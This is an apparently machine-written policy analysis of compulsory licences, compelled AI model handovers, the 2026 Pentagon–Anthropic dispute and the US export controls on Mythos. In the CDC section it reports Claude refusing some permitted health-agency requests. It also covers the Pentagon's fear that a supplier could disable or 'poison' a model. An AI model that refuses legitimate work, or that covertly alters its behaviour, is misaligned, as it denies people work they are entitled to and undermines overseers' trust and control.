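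The licences mostly produced little supply, as sceptics say. The exception is remdesivir, a small molecule that a competent drug maker can produce from published chemistry. Even there, Gilead had itself licensed manufacturers in India, Pakistan and Egypt in May 2020 to supply 127 countries. Hungary and Russia weren't among them, so they had a stronger reason to act alone.

The two claims are more compatible than their advocates suggest. A government's threat to override a patent is credible when a factory is ready to make the product without the owner's help, as was true of Cipro and remdesivir. Without such a factory, the supplier can treat the threat as a bluff.

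Russia's later conduct shows how such a power can be misused. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, its government set compensation for patent owners from "unfriendly" countries at zero, for reasons unrelated to its health emergency. When a law lets the government that benefits from a licence decide the payment, an independent court needs to be able to review that decision, so the right to review in Article 31 matters as much as the right to payment.

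### Why vaccines were the hard case

Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid patents while the pandemic lasted. This gave manufacturers everywhere roughly what a compulsory licence on those patents would have, free of charge. No other company brought a copy of the vaccine to market during the pandemic.

Other companies' patents were one obstacle, as Moderna's dispute with Arbutus and Genevant shows, but know-how was a bigger one. A vaccine maker has to wrap fragile genetic material in tiny fatty particles of a consistent size and prove to a regulator that each batch matches the vaccine used in the trials. The patent describes the invention, but much of the knowledge needed to make it at scale is held in internal documents and by the people who run the plant.

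To get around this, the World Health Organization (WHO) chose South Africa in June 2021 for a hub that would work out how to make mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer sold, and teach manufacturers in poorer countries. Moderna, Pfizer and Pfizer's partner BioNTech did not agree to share their processes. Afrigen, a Cape Town company, started from the published genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine and had made its own version in the laboratory by February 2022.

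Afrigen made its laboratory batch quickly, but it still had to scale up the process, test the vaccine in animals and run human trials before the vaccine could be licensed. Meanwhile, demand for Covid vaccine collapsed. The hub turned towards other diseases, such as tuberculosis, and none of its Covid vaccine reached the public during the pandemic. AstraZeneca, by contrast, shared its process with the Serum Institute of India, which had made more than a billion doses by early 2022.

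The hub is an imperfect test. It started more than a year into the pandemic with modest funds, and the WHO also wanted it to train people for the next pandemic. AstraZeneca's vaccine was also an easier type to make in existing plants. But the gap between a laboratory sample after eight months and a billion doses is so large that know-how must explain a good part of it.

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend the TRIPS treaty's rules on trade secrets as well as patents, but the decision of June 2022 covered only patents. Even the original proposal would not have required companies to teach others their methods. It would have let a government demand documents without breaking the treaty, but the government would still have had to write and enforce a law to do so.

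### The EU's crisis licence

The European Union adopted its own system in December 2025, and it drew the line at the same place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), in force since 19 January 2026, lets the European Commission grant one compulsory licence for the whole Union instead of leaving the matter to 27 national systems. The Commission can do this only if all four of these conditions hold:

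- The EU has formally declared a crisis under one of three laws. Two concern public health, and the third is the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which also governs priority requests.
- Suppliers need the patented invention to provide products that are indispensable in the crisis.
- Other means, including a voluntary licence, could not secure those products within a reasonable time.
- The patent owner has had a chance to comment.

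The Commission first publishes a notice, then asks an advisory body of national experts for a non-binding opinion. In urgent cases, the Commission can make the licence apply immediately. It also sets the payment, taking into account the economic value of the use and any public money that helped to develop the invention. The EU's Court of Justice can review both the licence and the payment. The licence expires automatically when the crisis mode ends, and the licensee may not export what it makes under it.

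The regulation covers patents, published patent applications and two related rights. It excludes defence products and does not affect copyright law, including the EU's rules on software. It also "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets".

Article 13 tells the owner and the licensee to avoid acts or omissions that could undermine the licensing process. ECTA (2026), a European association of intellectual property practitioners, asks whether a licensee could rely on this duty to obtain the know-how that is sometimes needed to use a patent. The licensee probably could not, because a general duty of good conduct is unlikely to override an explicit statement about trade secrets. The regulation's fines, up to €300,000, also apply only to the licensee, so the Commission has no penalty for an owner who simply withholds know-how.

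The regulation would help very little in a cyber attack on hospitals. Such an attack isn't itself one of the listed crises, so the Council would first have to activate the internal market emergency mode, or the attack would have to cause a public health emergency. Even then, the licence would cover the patents around an AI model but none of its files. The regulation's record-keeping rules are more useful as a template. The licensee must record how much it makes and publish the quantities and destinations, and the Commission can inspect its books if it suspects a breach. A law on AI could require the same for each use of a model that a company is compelled to provide, with the sensitive details going to an auditor.

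### What a patent licence would give a government that needs a model

Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind most language models, in a 2017 paper, and Google holds a patent on it. A compulsory licence for that patent would permit a government to build a transformer, which thousands of engineers already know how to do, but would not supply the training data, the months of computing or the resulting weights.

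The weights are a trade secret, and TRIPS has no counterpart to Article 31 for trade secrets. It does require states to protect secret information against acquisition "contrary to honest commercial practices". A state could argue that a public law with compensation isn't dishonest, or invoke the treaty's exception for essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency.

The copyright route is no easier. Section 1498 lets the US government copy a protected work and pay for it, apparently without owing extra for deliberate copying. Law360's *Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Copyright Award Against Gov't* reports that an appeals court threw out an award over unauthorised copies of software for a military health records project, partly because the trial judge had added damages for wilfulness. But it's unclear whether copyright covers model weights, since a training process produces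 them rather than a person. Even if it does, an agency can't copy weights without access to them.

Section 1498 doesn't mention trade secrets, so the American government would need another power to take the files against a company's will. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The government could still try to use the Act's power to allocate materials and facilities. It is already contested whether that power can be used to cancel a usage policy, and using it to take a company's most valuable secret would require an even broader reading.

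The company might also raise a free speech objection, but that argument looks weaker here than against an order to retrain its model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of legal challenges to AI regulation, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

### What a working handover needs

Suppose Congress, or another country's parliament, passed a law requiring an AI company to hand over a model in an emergency. An order that asked only for "the model" would probably fail for the same reason as an order overriding only a vaccine patent. The agency would need five things, and the order should name each one.

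- **Weights.** The agency needs the exact version that it tested, with the configuration files and the program that turns text into the units the model reads. Providers often run smaller companion models beside the main one to speed it up, and without them the same chips may answer far fewer requests.
- **Serving software.** This splits the model across many chips and handles many users at once. Free programs can do it for openly published designs, but a closed model with an unusual design may need the provider's own code.
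- **Chips.** A provider may have tuned its software for one maker's chips. If the agency has another kind, its engineers must adapt the software before they can answer the first request.
- **Safeguards.** The filters, usage monitoring and logs run separately from the weights. An agency that takes only the weights gets a model without those controls and without a record of what its staff did with it.
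- **Staff.** Somebody has to start the system, notice when its answers get worse, and find out why. An order can bind the company, but its engineers can resign.

Transferring a model is still much easier than transferring a vaccine process, because the weights can be copied exactly. Independent cloud companies regularly serve new open-weight models within days of publication, often with code the developer prepared for them. A cooperative handover of a closed model could perhaps take a week or two. An uncooperative one could take months, and a company could cause much of the delay by answering only the questions the engineers thought to ask.

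The lesson of the mRNA hub applies more strongly after the handover. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues that a seized model loses value over time because the knowledge needed to build its successor is partly tacit, and the state can't seize the tacit part. jhallard admits that this may change, because companies will depend on fewer people as they automate their research, and governments are good at pressuring a handful of executives.

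If the agency does need to compel access to a model, the cloud company that already runs it may be a better target than the developer. The host has the weights, chips, software and staff who know the system, so the order would create no new copy. The Serum Institute was in a similar position because it had already learned the manufacturing process. This won't work for every model, because Google runs its own models on its own computers, and a developer that rents computers elsewhere may hold the keys the host needs to run the model. An agency could avoid compelling anyone by negotiating a deposit of the weights in advance.

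### Paying for a trade secret

The leading American case on compensation is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on the product's safety. The agency used such data to assess rivals' products and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property, so the Constitution requires just compensation if the government takes it.

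Monsanto won only in part, for a reason that matters to anyone drafting a law on AI. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed companies confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978, the statute set out how the EPA would use companies' data. A company that submitted data anyway accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell, and the government owed it nothing more. The Court also refused to halt the scheme beforehand, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

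A government could therefore reduce the compensation it owes by making the duty to hand over a model a condition of a deal the company chooses to accept, such as a subsidy or a grid connection. It probably couldn't make that duty a condition of simply being allowed to sell AI. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court said that selling produce across state lines wasn't a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return.

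Compensation usually means market value, which depends on what the government does with the files. In a hypothetical example, a model will earn its owner $3bn over the six months before free alternatives catch up. If an agency runs a copy only for its own analysts, the company loses little more than the agency's fees, say $300m. If the copy leaks to competitors on the first day, the company could lose most of the $3bn. A 5% chance of such a leak adds about $150m to the expected loss, so fair compensation would be closer to $450m.

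A law that lets an agency order a company to hand over secret files should say who bears the loss if they leak. If the company bears it, the agency has less reason to guard the files, and the company has more reason to resist the order. Promising to fully compensate the company for leaks from the government's copy would address both problems, although it could leave the public with a very large bill.

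### Theft and future investment

Money would not cover the harm that stolen weights could do to everyone else. A compelled handover is riskier than a negotiated deposit because it is rushed, the agency may never have stored anything so valuable, and the people who know how to protect the weights may not help. An independent security inspection would lower the risk, but an agency in the middle of an attack doesn't have time for one, so it should have its systems inspected in advance. If they fail the inspection, it should ask for an order against the cloud host instead.

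The effect on investment is harder to judge. In jhallard's scenario, one forced concession leads a few senior researchers to leave, investors start to price in political risk, and the company struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The steps are plausible, though jhallard presents them as a thought experiment. In the first test, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, and in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked an Anthropic model first. But the test was mild because the government never carried out the threat, so investors haven't yet seen a seizure.

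One historical case suggests that overriding patents need not reduce invention. After the First World War, the US licensed German-owned chemical patents to American firms. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American invention in the affected fields rose by about 20%, although the gain took years to appear. But the German owners had been wartime enemies, and the US had little reason to care whether they kept investing. A government that takes an AI company's weights will usually want the same company to build the next model.

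Investors would probably worry less about a narrow power than about a vague one. They can estimate the financial risk of a law that names the emergencies, fixes how a court will value the model and makes the agency delete its copy afterwards, but not of an official's hint that the government will find a way. Even a narrow law would slightly weaken the incentive to build the best model if that is the only one the state can take. A developer might also keep its strongest model for internal use, where no agency would have tested it or know to ask for it.

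## When supplier and government disagree about permitted uses

Priority orders and compulsory licences help a government whose supplier can't make enough of something or charges too much for it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about permitted uses. Anthropic was willing to supply its model Claude, and had done so since 2024, but it would not let the Pentagon use Claude in two ways. The dispute led to a government-wide ban on Anthropic, two lawsuits and two conflicting court rulings a month apart.

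### The two restrictions

The fullest record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. It used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners from March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m to build AI into the department's work.

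The usage policy for these customers was looser than the public one. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given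 the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not concede the point to Anthropic without an exception to Hegseth's policy.

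### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its product endangers government systems, and bar it from working with the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. No court has tested that use of the Act.

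Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On a more charitable reading, the Pentagon may have thought that the product was essential but its maker unreliable, in which case either compelling or replacing the maker would make some sense.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then issued an order to designate the company and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

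The department issued the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo from the day before in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here", but they never signed it.

### What Anthropic could control

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government produced no evidence for this. Anthropic's evidence, which nobody rebutted, was that after it hands a model over to the department or a contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask. Claude Gov scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring can't block anything. The department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. By the summer, the government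 had dropped the shutdown claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

So the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them inside government systems or know whether officials were obeying them. That weakens both sides' accounts of what was at stake, because the restrictions could not have stopped an operation, as the Pentagon feared they might, or an official who was prepared to ignore them. They could still have given Anthropic grounds to sue if a breach came to light, and a contract term probably restrains officials who mean to follow the rules.

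Refusals trained into the model can also get in the way of government work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025, when Claude refused some of its requests. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC blamed the company or disliked the outcome. She was right that this wasn't sabotage. But the fix took some time (an email in the record describes the problem as "almost resolved"), and a health agency might not have that time in a fast-moving outbreak. An agency whose normal work resembles what the safeguards are meant to catch, as a disease agency's presumably does, should get a version made for it and test that version on its own requests before it needs the answers.

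Two other incidents worried the Pentagon more. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin interpreted this as an offer of flexibility, not an attempt to gain a role in operational decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a commander would not want to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack.

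The other incident concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that, according to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

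### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows use for all lawful purposes and refers to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that it controls and with the involvement of OpenAI staff with security clearances. Within days, after public criticism, the two sides added a sentence barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

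The Information published what it said was a memo from Amodei to Anthropic's staff that called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the criticism has some merit, because a clause that permits any lawful use doesn't protect people from surveillance that the law allows.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that had no access to its model after delivery with one that could filter requests as they came in. That is an odd choice for a department whose stated fear was a remote shutdown. The choice makes more sense if the department mainly objected to a private company writing its own rules into a military contract.

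### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately, because Congress sends cases under the newer law straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
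| What they may do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who may use it | The defence secretary, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The law sets other safeguards, including a report to Congress | Required first, unless urgent |
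| Ruling | Judge Lin struck down the designation, 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1, 25 September |

Both laws also require a written finding that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

Lin provisionally blocked all the measures in March, and in August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company that makes this claim has to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then has to show that it would have acted the same way anyway. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as the company became hostile "through the press". Officials had worked under the same two restrictions for two years while praising Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument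 became public.

The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. But it also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the designation, so the refusal to sign could not explain it.

Her other findings concerned law and procedure. She read "adversary" and the verbs that follow it as referring to covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The company received no warning or chance to reply, although it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract. Nobody recorded which milder measures the department had considered. The government conceded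 that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

Although Lin ruled for Anthropic on other points, she rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the department is free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against court control over how the military gets vital AI during a conflict. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they also didn't want to make the government prolong its dealings with an "unwanted vendor",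 though they called the questions in the case "novel and difficult".

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited the argument over the overseas operation, which left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

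According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that "manipulate" in the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He gave little weight to the lack of a remote switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version and the department can't rely on models that are never updated. He also found that Hegseth didn't have to study every contractor's use of Claude in search of a milder measure, since he could reasonably prefer a "clean break". The department gave no advance notice, but the majority concluded that earlier notice would have made no difference, because Anthropic responded to the reasons the department sent on 19 March and Hegseth still refused to change his mind on 3 June. On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for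 refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same list limit "manipulate" to deceptive acts, and that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

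The majority is right that a department that needs new versions every few months depends on the developer's future choices, and testing may not catch every reluctance trained into a model. But its reading of the statute is hard to limit. OpenAI and the other large developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so they would all be "manipulating" their products, including the ones the Pentagon bought in place of Claude. The remaining limits are the findings that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on both. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a narrower kind of threat.

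The two rulings conflict only in part. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, which is worded more narrowly, and it was not reviewing the government-wide ban. But the two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin's explanation fits the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic much better, because Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is no reason to stop a caterer with a military contract from using Claude for its accounts. The D.C. Circuit's explanation fits the narrower decision to remove Claude from the department's own systems, which any dissatisfied customer might have made.

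Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands and Lin's order blocks the rest. Heads of other agencies can also use the 2018 law, so a health or energy department could try the same thing against its own AI supplier.

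### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In a statement from the institute, Joel Thayer said that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

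Emergencies strengthen this argument, because a phrase like "mass surveillance" is clear only in easy cases. Suppose the cyber agency in the hospital attack wants a model to search the internet traffic of millions of Americans for signs of the intruder. That could be considered mass surveillance or network defence. Somebody has to decide which within the hour, and it's hard to see why that should be the supplier's lawyer. An agency with several suppliers might also have to follow each supplier's rules at once.

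A supplier that rejects a term has no veto as long as the customer can use another supplier. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The word "lawful" is also a weaker limit than it seems, because in secret programmes the government's own lawyers usually decide what it covers, and a court may never consider the question.

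The supplier's case is strongest on weapons. A developer has tested its model and knows how it fails. If the developer thinks that Claude will misidentify targets, refusing to sell it for targeting protects soldiers as well as civilians, and an official who hasn't run the tests is badly placed to overrule the developer. An early critique of the designation in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, found serious legal problems in what Hegseth and Trump did, but still granted that Claude posed some concerning problems of vendor reliability.

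The supplier's claim to special knowledge is weaker on surveillance. Anthropic did make a technical point, that Claude might gather too much, but its main objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology. That may well be true, but it is a judgment about what the law ought to be, and a company is no more entitled to make it than anyone else. Like any seller, a company can still refuse to sell, and sometimes its refusal may be the only safeguard left.

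Both arguments support legislation by Congress. A contract that permits "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does, and a supplier's restriction lasts only until the government finds a more willing company. A statute would bind every supplier and agency, survive a change of secretary, and set limits that negotiators could not trade away. Legislators could also hear from developers about reliability and from officers about military need, then define mass surveillance before an attack makes the definition urgent.

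Congress may take years to act, and until then somebody's rules will apply by default. A reasonable interim contract would describe the disputed uses through examples, name an official outside the chain of command to settle doubtful cases within hours, and require a record of each decision. The supplier would accept those decisions during an emergency and could end the contract afterwards with notice. Neither side would like this much, and a company that objects on principle might still refuse.

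### Who had the better fallback

| Stage | Pentagon's fallback | Anthropic's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, autumn 2025 | Keep using Claude Gov on the old terms | Keep the old contract and its other customers |
| Ultimatum, February 2026 | Other suppliers, with months of work to replace Claude; an untested order under the Defense Production Act | Lose the contract and perhaps billions in other business |
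| Spring 2026 | OpenAI, then seven more companies | Lin's injunction, and agencies' demand for Mythos |
| After 25 September 2026 | Several suppliers and a court-approved exclusion | Its remaining customers and a chance of a rehearing |

In the autumn, neither side urgently needed a new agreement because the old one was working. The January memo changed that by making the old terms unacceptable to the department. Hegseth said in February that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's quick announcement suggests that at least one was ready to sign. But the six-month phase-out suggests that Claude was already doing work that other models couldn't take over immediately.

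Anthropic could bear losing the contract alone, which was worth at most $100m a year, but the designation was a much bigger threat. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". Even a $2bn loss would be 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic made these estimates as a litigant, and the government pointed out that its revenue kept growing, though by then Lin had blocked the measures.

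Under the half-and-half rule, a threat to make the supplier's fallback $2bn worse should have shifted the terms by $1bn in the government's favour, five times the value of the whole agreement. Anthropic refused anyway, so either it didn't believe the threat or it wouldn't drop the two restrictions even to avoid a $2bn loss. The second seems more likely, given what Amodei had written in public. Such a threat also works best before the government acts on it. Once Hegseth carried it out, Anthropic had much less to lose by holding firm and a good reason to sue.

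The exclusion may have strengthened the government's bargaining position with other suppliers. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and a department with eight suppliers is less vulnerable to one supplier's demands than a department that relies on Claude. Other developers now know what can happen if they refuse the government's terms, and the D.C. Circuit has made the threat more believable. But it's doubtful that fear produced these agreements. Hegseth said that the other suppliers had never objected to his terms, and OpenAI probably began negotiating its contract before the exclusion, since an afternoon is too short to negotiate one from scratch.

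The costs are easier to identify. The government went back to Anthropic within weeks. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and NASA, like the National Security Agency, reportedly began using it, which showed Anthropic that its product was still hard to do without. Excluding one of the strongest developers also weakens competition among the Pentagon's remaining suppliers.

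Suppliers may also charge more to cover the risk of similar treatment, sell the government a plainer product, or stay away. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of computer and communications companies, says that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Nobody has yet measured any effect on prices or the number of bidders. The exclusion probably helped the Pentagon on terms of use, since its remaining suppliers are reluctant to fight over them, but hurt its access to the best model, which an agency would miss most in an emergency.

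The Pentagon could have got most of the benefit without finding that an American company was a threat to national security. It could have signed the other suppliers first, moved the work to them while Claude was still running, and then let the agreement with Anthropic lapse. Lin's ruling leaves that course open. For an overseer, the most useful warning sign in this record is that the same official negotiated the contract and wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic. A rule separating those two jobs would make it easier to tell a real security finding from a bargaining move.

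## When the provider or its government is abroad

The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act because Anthropic is an American company. A foreign government can't issue a rated order to a company in San Francisco, and the company's home government can stop the supply even when the company is willing to provide it. European agencies ran into both problems in 2026. Anthropic initially excluded them from access to its strongest cyber models, and soon after it reversed that decision, the US government took over deciding who got access.

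### Who chose the users of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it publicly, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything as capable. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, puts the group at roughly 200, including the US government.

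At first no EU institution had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, also asked for access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to a new model of its own.

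Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told them that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely.

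In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went to a smaller group. Three days after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

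| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes only to Glasswing members | Anthropic |
| 1 June | Anthropic offers ENISA a place | Anthropic, after weeks of European pressure |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go dark worldwide | Commerce; Anthropic decided how to comply |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations get Mythos 5 back | Commerce |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws its order | Commerce, once Anthropic accepted conditions |
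| July | The White House approves who may use restricted models | The White House, by press accounts |
| September | ENISA starts testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic; any part Washington played is not public |

European governments were only ever applicants. The one thing they could decide was whether to accept the security terms.

Dragos and Cisco, two American companies with early access, kept the older Preview after the cut-off. ENISA lost its access, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. It isn't clear that ENISA had ever used the model, so it may have lost only the prospect of access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the June agreement as one in principle, and the Commission confirmed testing only in September.

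ENISA still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1 in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. Both companies answer to the US government, so that government can't fully explain Anthropic's delay. Some of the delay probably came from Anthropic's own caution and the talks over security.

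### The letter of 12 June

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department claimed two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let Commerce require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

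Both claims are open to challenge. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a hosted model sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give the department power to control such use.

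Commerce could answer that access does give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies. The regulations don't support this argument much, because they exclude compiled software even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the original code. The rule on military intelligence fits the letter even less well, because it applies to a few named countries and the letter covered all foreigners.

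A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether the letter was lawful. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, citing a new evaluation of the risks. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems and dealing with them. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

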